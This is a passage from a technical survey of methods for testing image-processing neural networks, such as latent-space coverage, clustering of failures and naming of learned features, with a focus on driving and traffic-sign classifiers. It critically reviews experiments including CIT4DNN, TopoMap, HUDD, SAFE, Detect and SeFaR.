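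Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, use a variational autoencoder to measure how varied a set of tests is. They illustrate the method with dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on black that differ in horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the system's training images.
2. Discard the numbers in its code that stay almost the same for every image. In the example, the code has ten numbers, and five of them carry no information.
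3. Cut the range of each remaining number into intervals that random codes hit equally often. With four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
4. Filter out test images that do not resemble the training data.
5. Encode the remaining test images and count how many of the possible intervals they hit.

The example has four test images, one of which is entirely black and fails the filter in step 4. Five numbers with four intervals each give 20 intervals, and the three remaining images hit 11 of them, so the coverage is 55%. A tester can use the nine missing intervals to decide which images to add. Dola and colleagues choose two codes that hit all nine and decode them into two new images, which brings the coverage to 100%.

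Counting single intervals would miss failures that require a combination, such as a small shape in a corner, so the method can count pairs or triples instead. Counting complete combinations is infeasible because several of the image collections in the study have around 10⁸¹ of them.

On dSprites, the numbers in the code happen to match properties that a person can name, but Dola and colleagues do not rely on this. Even if a property is spread over several numbers or mixed with others in one number, the intervals together still cover the whole range, which is enough to measure variety. An engineer who wants to know what a gap means has to decode it and look at the resulting image.

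The filter prevents nonsense images from inflating the score, a problem with neuron coverage. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that the measure therefore counts only inputs that follow the same distribution as the training data. If a driving network's training footage contains no snow, a good snow test may add nothing to coverage. Zohdinasab and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding autoencoders in DeepTheia, since an autoencoder's codes can be less accurate for images unlike its training data.

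### Generating tests for every combination

CIT4DNN, described in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), uses the same intervals to generate tests. It uses a covering array, a software testing tool that fits many combinations into few tests. For example, three numbers that can each be low (L) or high (H) have eight complete combinations, but the four tests LLL, LHH, HLH and HHL contain every possible pair of values for any two of the numbers.

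For MNIST, the code has nine numbers and CIT4DNN divides each into 20 intervals, which gives 512 billion complete combinations. It covers every combination of intervals for any three of the numbers with about 14,700 images. It makes each image by decoding a random code from within a chosen combination, and does not search for failures.

A tester can also restrict the tests to rare inputs. Almost all random codes lie at a similar distance from the centre of the latent space, so CIT4DNN looks for codes unusually far from it or close to it. In the rarest setting, these make up about one in 10,000 random codes, so random sampling is a slow way to find them. On MNIST, an hour of random sampling generated 1.5 billion codes but missed 12% of the triples, while CIT4DNN covered them all in 74 seconds.

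Variety in the autoencoder's codes also produces variety in features that people chose by hand, at least for digits. Dola and colleagues placed CIT4DNN's digits on maps of luminosity, moves and orientation, the hand-made features from DeepHyperion-CS. Counting both ordinary and rare inputs, CIT4DNN filled more map cells in under two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS did in an hour. However, DeepHyperion-CS tries to push each input towards failure as well as fill cells.

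Dola and colleagues found errors by counting disagreements between two networks, as DeepXplore does. For steering, the networks disagreed if they steered in opposite directions and their angles differed by more than 5% of the output range. Besides digits and clothing, the researchers used runway images from an aircraft and 160-by-320-pixel frames from Udacity's driving simulator. The last column of the table gives the share of real test images with at least one generated image close by, which measures how well the autoencoder imitates each collection.

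| Images | Disagreements, ordinary inputs | Disagreements, rarest inputs | Real images with a generated one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 75% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% | 57% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% | 77% |
| Aircraft runway | 12.9% | 17.0% | 90% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% | 27% |

The driving results come from two steering networks, DAVE-2 and Epoch, which disagreed on about 1,570 of 26,000 ordinary images. Driving is the only case where rare inputs caused no more disagreements than ordinary ones. Dola and colleagues suggest this could be because the number of driving tests stayed the same, while it grew for other datasets. But the number of house-number tests also stayed the same, and disagreements on those tests still rose by a third.

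A better explanation, based on the last column, is that the autoencoder reproduced only a small part of the variety in the driving frames, so a rare code may not have produced a rare road scene. Two networks can easily give different outputs for a blurred image, and nobody checked how many of the 1,570 images still showed a road that a car could follow.

### Finding failure regions without a hypothesis

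Testers often start from a defect hypothesis, a guess about what will break the system, such as poor light or a dirty lens. They then produce images with that property. Like manually defined feature axes, these guesses cover only weaknesses that somebody thinks of. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder to supply the properties instead, and tests the method on classifiers of German traffic signs.

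They use a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives a class label along with the code. The label determines which sign appears, which leaves the code free to represent properties that all signs share, such as brightness, blur and size. A test then takes four steps:

1. Choose a sign and draw a random code of 16 numbers.
2. Decode the code and run the classifier on the image.
3. Calculate how to change each number to make the correct answer less likely, and move it by 0.05 in that direction. Repeat this 20 times, but never move a number more than 0.5 from its starting value.
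4. Keep the code if the classifier now fails.

Finally, a clustering algorithm groups the failing codes that lie close together. Each group is a failure region, and decoding its centre gives the engineer a typical image. Step 3 needs access to the classifier's internals.

The search produced 86,000 tests in about seven minutes, and the classifier failed on 76% of them, compared with 8% for random codes. A stronger classifier failed on 44%, compared with 2% for random codes. The rate ranged from 2.6% for "no entry" to almost 100% for "bicycles crossing". Failures tended to be more common for signs with few training images. This could be a weakness of the classifier, but the autoencoder also had few examples of those signs to learn from. Speth and colleagues rely on the label to guarantee the content of the image and did not ask people whether the failing signs were still readable.

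They tested whether the groups point to a real fault by planting one. They mislabeled 10% of the training images, choosing those with bright surroundings, and trained a faulty classifier on the result. For the "no passing" sign, the search found a region of 385 failing codes whose central image had a bright border. In the latent space, this region was 0.41 from the average code of bright-bordered images, while the sound classifier's failure regions were all more than 1.09 away. The method therefore found the planted fault without anyone having to guess beforehand that brightness mattered.

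The test favored the method, because Speth and colleagues had picked a property that they knew the autoencoder represented. The method cannot find a fault that the code cannot express. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the autoencoder produced only blurred images, and they could not test a classifier. Close-up pictures of traffic signs are much simpler than pictures of a whole street. In a full camera frame, a faded lane line covers so few pixels that an autoencoder can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error, and no search of its codes would then find a failure that depends on the line.

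## How can images be grouped without choosing axes first?

DeepTheia finds its axes automatically but still divides them into a grid, which can split a group of similar images. A clustering algorithm instead sorts images, without a grid, into clusters whose members have similar embeddings. Each cluster can have its own size and shape. TopoMap, which De Vita and colleagues first posted in September 2025 and revised in October 2026, clusters all the available inputs, whether or not the system under test handles them correctly. An older line of work, which began in 2020 with the tool HUDD, clusters only the images on which the system failed. Researchers have tried both approaches on steering networks.

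### Scoring a clustering by its hardest pair

There are many ways to embed an image and many clustering algorithms, and they produce different groups. TopoMap tries a range of combinations and picks one as follows:

1. Embed all the training and test inputs. The candidate methods include principal component analysis and t-SNE, which usually places images in two or three dimensions and tries to keep each one close to its nearest neighbours.
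2. Run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings, and label every input with the number of its cluster.
3. Return to the original images and train a new neural network to predict these labels.
4. Run this network on the test inputs and calculate how well it tells apart each pair of clusters.
5. Score the combination by its worst pair, and keep the combination with the highest score.

The network in step 3 replaces a person who would look at two groups of images and try to work out how they differ. TopoMap does not use the system under test, so the same clusters can be reused for any system that works on the same images.

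For step 4, take two clusters *A* and *B*, and let *A* be the smaller. Write *n*_AA for the number of inputs from *A* that the network assigns to *A*, and *n*_BA for the number from *A* that it assigns to *B*. In the same way, *n*_BB inputs from *B* go to *B*, and *n*_AB go to *A*. Inputs that the network assigns to a third cluster do not count for this pair, so the sizes are |*A*| = *n*_AA + *n*_BA and |*B*| = *n*_BB + *n*_AB. With the weight *w* = |*B*|/|*A*|, the weighted pairwise accuracy is

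(*w n*_AA + *n*_BB) / (*w n*_AA + *n*_BB + *w n*_BA + *n*_AB).

The weight stops the larger cluster from dominating the result. The formula simplifies to ½(*n*_AA/|*A*| + *n*_BB/|*B*|), which is the average of the two clusters' success rates. Guessing at random gives 0.5.

De Vita and colleagues work through an example with ten inputs in three clusters. The network assigns them like this:

| True cluster | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C |
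|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network never confuses A with B, so that pair scores 1. For A and C, four inputs from A and two from C count, so C gets a weight of 2 and the score is (2 + 2×1)/(2 + 2×1 + 2 + 2×1) = 1/2. For B and C, three inputs from B and two from C count, so C gets a weight of 3/2 and the score is (2 + 1.5)/(2 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5) = 7/12. The whole clustering takes the score of its hardest pair, A and C, which is 1/2.

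Because the score ignores third clusters, it is lenient when there are many clusters. Suppose there are 90 clusters of equal size, and the network gets half of each one right and spreads its errors evenly over the other 89. Every pair then scores about 0.99, although the network is wrong half the time. With nine clusters, the same error rate would give about 0.89.

### The rule for the number of clusters

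Several clustering algorithms need to know in advance how many clusters to make. Trying every number would take too long, so TopoMap uses the correct answers that come with the data. It starts with as many clusters as there are classes, *n*. Each cluster takes the most common class among its training inputs as its prediction for its test inputs, and TopoMap records the accuracy *α*(*k*) of these predictions for *k* clusters. It then adds another *n* clusters and repeats. It stops when the accuracy has levelled off, meaning that the average gain per added cluster over the last two steps is below 0.001:

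(*α*(*k*) − *α*(*k* − 2*n*)) / 2*n* < 0.001.

De Vita and colleagues reason that once the accuracy levels off, further splits would separate the inputs only by irrelevant details.

Steering data has no classes, so the method divides the angles into three ranges: more than one standard deviation below zero, within one standard deviation of zero, and more than one above. With *n* = 3, the rule can almost never stop before nine clusters. The search treats the accuracy before its first step as zero, so it would stop at three or six clusters only if the accuracy were below 0.6%. Nine is the first number at which the rule compares two measured accuracies, *α*(9) and *α*(3), and it stops there if they differ by less than 0.6 percentage points.

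On the driving data, the rule stopped at the first opportunity, with nine clusters. This may be because nine clusters capture everything relevant to steering, or because the three ranges are too coarse to guide the choice. If most frames show nearly straight driving, the middle range wins the vote in nearly every cluster, and the accuracy stays flat however finely TopoMap divides the images. The rule also stopped at the first opportunity on a collection of news articles and a set of artificial eye images, so the number of driving clusters may depend more on the rule than on the driving images.

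### Nine clusters of driving frames

The driving data consists of frames from Udacity's simulator, each with 51,200 pixel values, and 2,432 of them are test frames. The best combination was t-SNE with BIRCH, an algorithm that adds each point to a nearby small group or starts a new one, then merges the groups down to the requested number. The average pair of clusters scored 0.998 and the hardest pair 0.994, the best hardest-pair score among the study's six collections. The worst hardest-pair score was 0.439, for speech recordings, which is worse than guessing even with the best combination TopoMap found.

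A score of 0.994 means that a network can almost always identify which of two clusters a frame belongs to. This is easier with nine large clusters than with 90 small ones. It may also be easy because frames recorded moments apart look nearly the same. If some of these frames are in the training set and others are in the test set, the network only has to recognise a stretch of road that appeared in the training set.

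Splitting 2,432 frames into nine clusters puts an average of about 270 in each. The clusters can probably separate frames that differ over large areas, such as in scene brightness or road layout. De Vita and colleagues see this in their examples of digits and everyday photographs, where the clusters differ in stroke thickness or background colour. But a faded lane line probably affects the clustering as little as it affects an autoencoder's code, so frames with good and faded lines would share a cluster.

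The clusters may not match driving manoeuvres, since the steering angles affect only the number of clusters, not which frames are grouped together. De Vita and colleagues left these frames out of their human study because the differences between them are often too subtle for people to recognise. An engineer who learns that failures concentrate in one cluster still has to look through a few hundred similar frames to find out why.

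De Vita and colleagues suggest that developers place new inputs on the finished map to track the progress of testing. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing a new image, so the network that predicts cluster membership would probably have to do this on the driving map.

### Deliberately faulty networks

De Vita and colleagues used mutation analysis to find out whether the clusters help to reveal faults. In mutation analysis, a tester deliberately damages copies of a program, called mutants, and checks whether a set of tests detects the damage. For neural networks, the tool DeepCrime produces mutants by repeating the training with a typical human mistake, such as mislabelled data or a badly chosen learning rate.

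Training is partly random, so De Vita and colleagues trained the original network and each mutant 20 times. A set of test inputs exposes a mutant if the performance of the mutant networks on that set differs from that of the original networks by a statistically significant and fairly large margin. An input is revealing if the mutants get it wrong more often than the originals do. A steering output counts as wrong if it is off by at least 0.3.

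For each mutant, they ranked the clusters by their share of revealing inputs and added clusters in that order until the selected inputs exposed the mutant. On average over the six collections, this took 9.25% of the test inputs. They then drew random selections of the same size and checked how often these also exposed the mutant.

| Collection | Clusters | Share of test inputs needed | Revealing inputs in the chosen clusters | Revealing inputs in random selections | Random selections that expose the mutant |
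|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 8.5% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 5.0% | 57.0% | 47.7% | 73.6% |
| Speech | 40 | 3.6% | 56.7% | 22.5% | 49.1% |
| News articles | 138 | 10.1% | 68.1% | 24.2% | 41.2% |
| Udacity driving frames | 9 | 30.3% | 22.3% | 17.4% | 87.6% |
| Artificial eye images | 27 | 4.0% | 80.9% | 68.0% | 98.8% |

The driving frames needed by far the largest share of the test inputs and had the lowest density of revealing inputs, partly because of the size of their clusters. TopoMap adds whole clusters, and an average cluster holds 11% of the driving frames but only 1.1% of the digits. Both 30.3% of the frames and 2.5% of the digits amount to between two and three average clusters, so the 9.25% partly reflects how finely TopoMap divided each collection.

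The results for the 26 driving mutants vary a lot with the type of mistake:

| Mistake in training | Mutants | Share of frames needed | Revealing frames in the chosen clusters | Revealing frames in random selections | Random selections that expose the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss function | 10 | 12.1% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 99.0% |
| Missing training data | 3 | 18.7% | 21.0% | 10.7% | 56.7% |
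| Wrong labels | 1 | 23.4% | 25.8% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Changed optimiser | 3 | 23.4% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 80.0% |
| Unbalanced training data | 2 | 23.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 90.0% |
| Overlapping outputs | 4 | 31.8% | 15.9% | 10.9% | 95.0% |
| Changed number of training rounds | 2 | 53.1% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Changed learning rate | 1 | 56.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 90.0% |

A steering network with the wrong loss function does worse on about 80% of all frames, so any handful of tests will expose it. Excluding mutants with this fault, the average density of revealing frames is 13.8% in the chosen clusters and 8.4% in random selections, so the clusters concentrate these frames only moderately. They helped most with missing training data, where the density doubled and random selections of the same size often failed to expose the mutant.

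One driving cluster was among those selected for 65% of the mutants. De Vita and colleagues take such overlaps as evidence that some regions expose many kinds of fault. Knowing where a weakened network fails first is useful, but a cluster that exposes most faults does little to help an engineer identify which one is present.

### Why the random comparison is uneven

The chosen clusters expose every mutant in the table above because De Vita and colleagues kept adding clusters until they did. To rank the clusters, they had already run each mutant on all the labelled test inputs, so they knew which inputs were revealing. The random selections didn't use this information. A tester who had it could skip the clusters and pick the revealing inputs directly.

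A fairer baseline would divide the test inputs into random groups of the same sizes as the clusters and rank those groups the same way. The density figures are a little more informative than the exposure rates because they show that revealing inputs are unevenly spread over the clusters. But ranking random groups would also find some with a somewhat higher density of revealing inputs.

The problem is worse for mutants that the full test set could not expose. On five of the collections, the chosen clusters exposed such mutants 74 percentage points more often than random selections did. But even a mutant that behaves exactly like the original will by chance do worse on some inputs over 20 training runs of each. A procedure that selects the clusters richest in those inputs, and then tests on the same 20 runs, may well find a difference. New training runs would show whether the difference is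 real. On the driving data, no selection exposed any of the 14 mutants that the full test set had missed, and De Vita and colleagues conclude that these probably behave like the original.

TopoMap was also compared with DeepGini, which can be used without knowing which inputs fail. DeepGini ranks inputs by how evenly a classifier spreads its scores over the classes, a sign of uncertainty. For the same number of digits, 45% of DeepGini's choices were revealing, compared with 25% of those from TopoMap's clusters. A tester with access to a classifier's scores would therefore do better to start with DeepGini, though it does not work for steering networks.

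### Clusters and hand-made cells on digits

De Vita and colleagues could compare TopoMap with DeepHyperion only on MNIST digits, because DeepHyperion's driving version generates roads for a simulator and does not sort existing frames. They made a separate map for each digit and adjusted DeepHyperion's grid until both methods had a similar number of groups, about 38 or 39 per digit.

De Vita and colleagues first measured how far the two maps agree. For each group on one map, they calculated the chance that two of its images, drawn with replacement, also share a group on the other. The average was 0.605, which they read as low similarity and so as a sign that the maps complement each other. The figure is hard to interpret because a group with one image always scores 1. TopoMap had made only 90 clusters for all ten digits, and about 39 of them contain any given digit, so many of those probably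 contain just a few examples of it.

They then repeated the mutation analysis on these maps. In TopoMap's selections, 96.2% of the inputs were revealing, compared with 88.2% for DeepHyperion. For mutants that the full test set could not expose, the figures were 89.0% and 77.2%. But the selections were tiny, averaging 2.7 images out of 10,000 for TopoMap and 4.5 for DeepHyperion, or 5.5 and 5.2 for the harder mutants. Someone who already knows which images are revealing could find a few groups made up mostly of such images in almost any division into small groups, so the comparison shows little about which map would lead an engineer to a weakness.

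A third test is more useful because it does not depend on picking the best groups. De Vita and colleagues ran six digit classifiers and measured the impurity of the TopoMap and DeepHyperion maps. Impurity is low when failures and successes fall into different groups. TopoMap's was lower for three classifiers and DeepHyperion's for the other three. On digits, automatic clusters therefore separate failures without experts about as well as features that people had to define and measure.

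### Clustering only the failures

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) starts from the images that a network got wrong. Its tool, HUDD, groups these images by the neurons involved in each error, assuming that errors with the same cause involve the same neurons.

HUDD measures a neuron's involvement by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. Each layer's heatmap is a table of its neurons' relevance. HUDD calculates the distance between the heatmaps of each pair of failing images and repeatedly merges the closest groups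 of images. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD mainly on networks that analyze images of the driver rather than the road. One classifies the direction of the driver's gaze, and HUDD sorted its 5,371 failures into 16 clusters. At five images per cluster, an engineer would look at 80 images. In one cluster, the eyes looked straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. Retraining can't fix this until someone adds the class. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) reports that HUDD also helped to find gaps in the training data and limits on what the simulator can control.

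The only road-related network in the study recognises traffic signs. Retraining it on new images that HUDD selected for their resemblance to the failure clusters raised its accuracy from 81.65% to 93.03%. When Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of new images without using clusters, accuracy rose to at most 92.73%, so nearly all of the gain came from having more data.

HUDD needs access to the network's internals. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAFE, a tool that works without this access. Like DeepTheia, SAFE takes its features from VGG16 and reduces them by principal component analysis, but it keeps 256 numbers per image instead of two. It then groups the images with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. An image is a core point if enough others lie within a set distance. Core points within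 that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with the images around them, and DBSCAN discards isolated images as noise. The clusters can have irregular shapes, and users don't have to choose how many there are.

Both teams checked their clusters against the settings of the simulators that had generated most of the images. If a cluster reflects a real cause, at least one setting, such as head angle, should vary much less within it than among all the failures. For the gaze network, at least one setting's variance was 90% lower in all of SAFE's clusters and in 93% of HUDD's. For a network that detects closed eyes, this was true of 100% of SAFE's clusters and 29% of HUDD's. SAFE's results are medians over ten runs, while HUDD's come from one. This check shows that the images in a cluster share something, but not that the shared property made the network fail.

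### Planting a known cause

To test that directly, the researchers needed failures whose causes they already knew. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, made such failures themselves:

1. Take test images that the network handles correctly.
2. Alter them in one known way, for example by darkening them, so that the network now fails.
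3. Mix the altered images with some of the network's ordinary failures.
4. Cluster the mixture without using any information about the alterations.
5. Check whether each alteration ends up in clusters of its own.

The test uses two measures, purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. Coverage is the share of planted causes for which at least 90% of the images in some cluster have that cause. Unlike TopoMap's mutation analysis, this test uses the planted causes only after the clusters are complete, so its design does not guarantee a good score.

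The study compared 99 combinations of features, methods for shortening them and clustering algorithms, on six networks. Four of the networks process images of people or seats inside the car. The other two, the steering network Autumn and the car detector CenterNet, process real road images. For each of these two, the mixture contained 90 images of each of five types: with added noise, blurred, darkened, shrunk inside a black border, and ordinary failures. The table gives the road results for five combinations that did well on purity. UMAP is similar to t-SNE, and K-means assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

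| Features, shortening, clustering | Steering: purity | Steering: clusters | Car positions: purity | Car positions: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98.1% | 37 | 96.6% | 13 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99.7% | 44 | 99.3% | 27 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 97.4% | 42 | 83.1% | 15 |
| VGG16, none, K-means | 97.3% | 2 | 99.7% | 3 |
| VGG16, UMAP, K-means | 90.3% | 3 | 97.8% | 3 |

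The cluster counts leave out clusters that contain only ordinary failures. All three combinations with DBSCAN recovered all four causes for both road networks. K-means also produced pure clusters, but two or three pure clusters can't cover four causes. With DBSCAN, an engineer would see the same four steering problems repeated across 37 to 44 clusters. Attaoui and colleagues consider this acceptable because a person can look through a small, pure cluster quickly.

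Attaoui and colleagues recommend the combination with VGG16, mainly because it handles rare causes best. Across all six networks, it covered every cause that accounted for more than 18% of the failing images, and 85% of the rarer causes. No combination did well with causes that accounted for less than 5%. Features from general-purpose networks also led to purer clusters than heatmaps did. They explain that blur or noise affects the whole picture, while a heatmap mostly shows which parts of the picture influenced the output.

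The same observation limits what the road results prove. The road experiments added noise, blur, darkness and a black border, which change every part of a frame and which a general-purpose network can easily tell apart. They did not add small changes, such as a worn lane line or the shadow of a tree. The in-car experiments did include smaller changes, such as sunglasses on a driver's face or an unfamiliar object on a seat. With VGG16, the clusters recovered all the causes for faces, where the changes cover much of the picture, but only four of the five for car seats.

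Attaoui and colleagues also tested the combinations on natural failures, which they had not planted. They could do this only for the three networks that analyze images of the driver's face and eyes, where they could infer from the simulator's settings likely causes such as a gaze close to the border between two classes. The VGG16 combination produced clusters for all of these suspected causes, with an average purity of 87%. There is no similar result for natural failures on road images.

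Clustering only the failures also leaves no successes to compare them with. If every frame in a cluster shows a wet road, rain may be the cause, or it may have rained throughout the test drive. TopoMap clusters all the inputs, so a tester can calculate the failure rate in each cluster and see whether the system fails more often on wet roads than on dry ones.

### From a cluster to new images

None of these methods generates images. HUDD and SAFE select from new images that someone else supplies. In one SAFE example, a simulator rendered 4,103 more images of heads, and SAFE picked the 154 that best matched its failure clusters.

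Clusters also form only where images already exist, so clustering can show that a region has few images, but not that a whole kind of scene is missing. A feature map with axes can have an empty cell, which shows a combination that no test has tried, such as a sharp bend on a winding road.

De Vita and colleagues leave generating new inputs for failure-prone regions to future work. One way to do it, suggested by DeepTheia's approach, is to vary the frames in a cluster with a diffusion model and keep the results that TopoMap's network assigns to the same cluster. However, that network must assign every image, even a meaningless one, to some cluster, so each new frame would still need a separate validity check.

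## How can a learned feature be given a name?

The axes of a DeepTheia map are principal components and have no names. If failures are concentrated at one end of an axis, a developer still doesn't know what kind of image to add to the training data. Comparing images from the two ends may suggest a name, but the images usually differ in several ways. TopoMap's clusters have only numbers, so the developer also has to work out what they represent.

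Newer tools help name learned features by using vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The tool Detect changes one learned feature at a time and has such a model judge the result. SeFaR turns words into image edits. X-Cluster and the methods tested on AD-Diff Bench describe groups of existing images.

### One feature at a time

A feature is easier to name if it controls a single visible property. Researchers call a latent space disentangled if changing one of its numbers changes only one property. StyleGAN comes fairly close. It uses its intermediate code *w* to calculate a list of numbers, called channels, for each layer of the generator. Raising one channel might change only the eyebrows of a generated face. On a measure where 1 means perfect disentanglement, the channels score 0.75 and *w* scores 0.54.

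Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use these channels in Detect. With a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, it works as follows:

1. Generate a face from a random code and record the classifier's raw score for glasses.
2. Estimate how strongly each of the 9,088 channels affects the score, by calculating gradients back through the classifier and the generator. Average the result over ten slightly noisy copies of the code.
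3. Keep the most sensitive channels, 15 from each of the earlier layers and 5 from each of the last ones.
4. Change one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score, and generate the face again.
5. Call the channel influential if the score changes by more than 40%.
6. Show a vision-language model the original face, the new face and a mask of the places where they differ. Ask whether glasses have appeared or disappeared.
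7. If they have not, label the channel spurious, because the classifier reacts to something irrelevant. If they have, label it relevant and adjust the change until the classifier's answer only just flips.

If *F*(*x*) is the score for the original image and *F*(*x*′) the score for the changed one, the test in step 5 is

|*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)| > 0.4 |*F*(*x*)|.

Suppose the classifier's score for glasses is 5 and drops to 2.6 when only the eyebrows change. The difference of 2.4 exceeds the threshold of 2, so the channel counts as spurious. The score remains positive, so the classifier still predicts glasses. A spurious feature in Detect is therefore a sign that the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, but it need not cause a misbehaviour.

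Step 2 needs access to the internals of the system under test. Without it, Detect can nudge every channel in turn and run the system each time, but this took 140 seconds per image instead of 6. It also worked much worse, lowering the score by an average of 0.06 instead of 0.58.

### Where Detect's names come from

In step 6, the vision-language model answers only a yes-or-no question about glasses. It doesn't have to identify a change in the eyebrows, so Detect sorts features into relevant and spurious without naming them. Chen and colleagues name the top ten spurious features of each system, such as eyebrow height, face width and lighting intensity, but they don't explain how they arrived at these names.

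On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 69 participants answered 1,069 questions about whether a change affected the glasses and which label a borderline image should have. The vision-language models agreed well with the participants on the labels and less well on whether a change affected the glasses. The participants did not judge whether "eyebrow height" was the right name for a feature.

The main experiment compared two glasses classifiers. One was ResNet50, with all its layers trained on faces. The other was SWAG, a transformer whose pretrained layers stayed fixed while a small new part learned the task.

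| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary faces | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Images with an influential change | 415 | 168 |
| Of these, change in the glasses | 329 (79%) | 55 (33%) |
| Influential channels | 94 | 60 |
| Channels labelled relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Channels labelled spurious | 36 | 56 |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate, yet most influential changes for SWAG left the glasses alone. Test accuracy would not have revealed that.

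The last three rows make naming look harder. Detect is supposed to give each channel one label by majority vote over several images, but the label counts add up to more than the number of channels. If all three rows cover the same channels, at least 10 of ResNet50's 94 and 35 of SWAG's 60 have both labels. A channel that adds glasses to one face and changes something else on another can't have a single correct name, even if the space is well disentangled on average.

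Chen and colleagues also ran Detect on the object detector YOLOv8, using pictures of single cars rather than driving scenes. The top spurious features have names such as colour saturation, bronze tint and contrast. Because the generator produces only cars, they treated every channel as irrelevant instead of using the vision-language model to decide. That assumption is risky, because a channel could make a car look more like a pick-up, and "truck" might then be a fair answer. In a photo collection, the detector finds 97.6% of the cars if "truck" counts as correct, but only 78.8% if it does not.

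Changing one channel gives a person less to interpret than blending whole images. On the car pictures, a version of Detect without step 6 took 3.2 seconds per test, compared with 51 for Mimicry. This version also kept more of the original image's structure, with a similarity of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for Mimicry. However, Mimicry's images were closer to the point where the detector's answer changes.

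A developer can use Detect's images without naming the features. Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet50 classifier on a mix of 80% ordinary faces and 20% generated ones. Its accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 99.7%. The vision-language model had labeled these borderline generated images, so the 100% measures agreement with that model.

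### Starting from a tree of words

In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) start with a word, so they don't have to find one for a learned feature. Their tool, SeFaR, tests a network against a written rule with a precondition and a required behaviour. One rule, derived from the Virginia driving code, is that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane.

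The tester also supplies a tree of concepts that should make no difference to the rule. The branch for the vehicle in front divides into type and colour. Type then divides into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. Each list ends with a blank, which allows SeFaR to add entries. For the rule about the vehicle in front, the test runs like this:

1. Take 100 images in which the precondition holds and the network obeys the rule.
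2. Tell an image editor based on a diffusion model to replace the vehicle in front and leave the rest of the scene alone. Make ten versions of each image.
3. Run the network on the 1,000 new images and keep those on which it accelerates.
4. Show a vision-language model each failing image next to its original. Ask whether the type or the colour changed. This is visual question answering.
5. Go back to the original images and edit only the colour, then only the type.
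6. For the new failures, ask which of the listed colours appeared and what else changed.
7. Compute an embedding of each answer and cluster the embeddings, so that "blue" and "dark blue" count as one concept. Keep the largest groups.
8. Test each of these concepts with edits of its own, and continue down the tree.

In the driving example, step 7 produced green, blue and teal, although nobody had listed teal. On the other branch, trucks appeared in more failures than any other vehicle type.

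The network under test predicts acceleration and steering from a single frame. Mozumder and colleagues took it from earlier work that had trained it to drive in the CARLA simulator. The 100 starting images come from generative models fitted to frames from that simulator, so the tests use no photographs of real roads. The table gives failure rates from the driving tests.

| Rule | Edit | Failure rate |
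|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a vehicle within 10 metres | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | Truck | 10.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane ahead is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| | Sky light and building | 40.8% |
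| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |

Only green clearly stands out for the first rule. Tests that changed the vehicle in front failed 10.8% of the time on average, so blue and truck are ordinary results. There is no failure rate for teal.

Clustering alone would have identified the wrong colour. Blue appeared in 69% of the image pairs, but painting the vehicle blue made the network fail far less often than painting it green. Step 4 uses only failures, so a colour can be common there just because the editor uses it often. Step 8 corrects for this by measuring how often each colour leads to failure.

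The named changes explain only part of the effect of changing the background. Changing the whole background broke the left-steering rule in 90.3% of cases, while the worst reported pair of named changes broke it in 51.3%. The difference could come from other combinations of changes or from side effects of editing most of the picture.

### Does the rule still apply after the edit?

An edit can break the precondition, for instance by moving the vehicle in front more than 10 metres away. Mozumder and colleagues trained a classifier to check each precondition. The driving images passed 91.3% of the time. Including two rover image sets, the average over all the sets was 93.4%.

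The driving classifiers are right only 94.5% of the time on average. If they err equally in both directions, a pass rate of 91.3% means that about 96% of the images actually satisfied the precondition. Between 4% and 9% of the images may therefore be invalid, which is too few to explain the failures with green vehicles but could account for many of the failures with blue vehicles and trucks.

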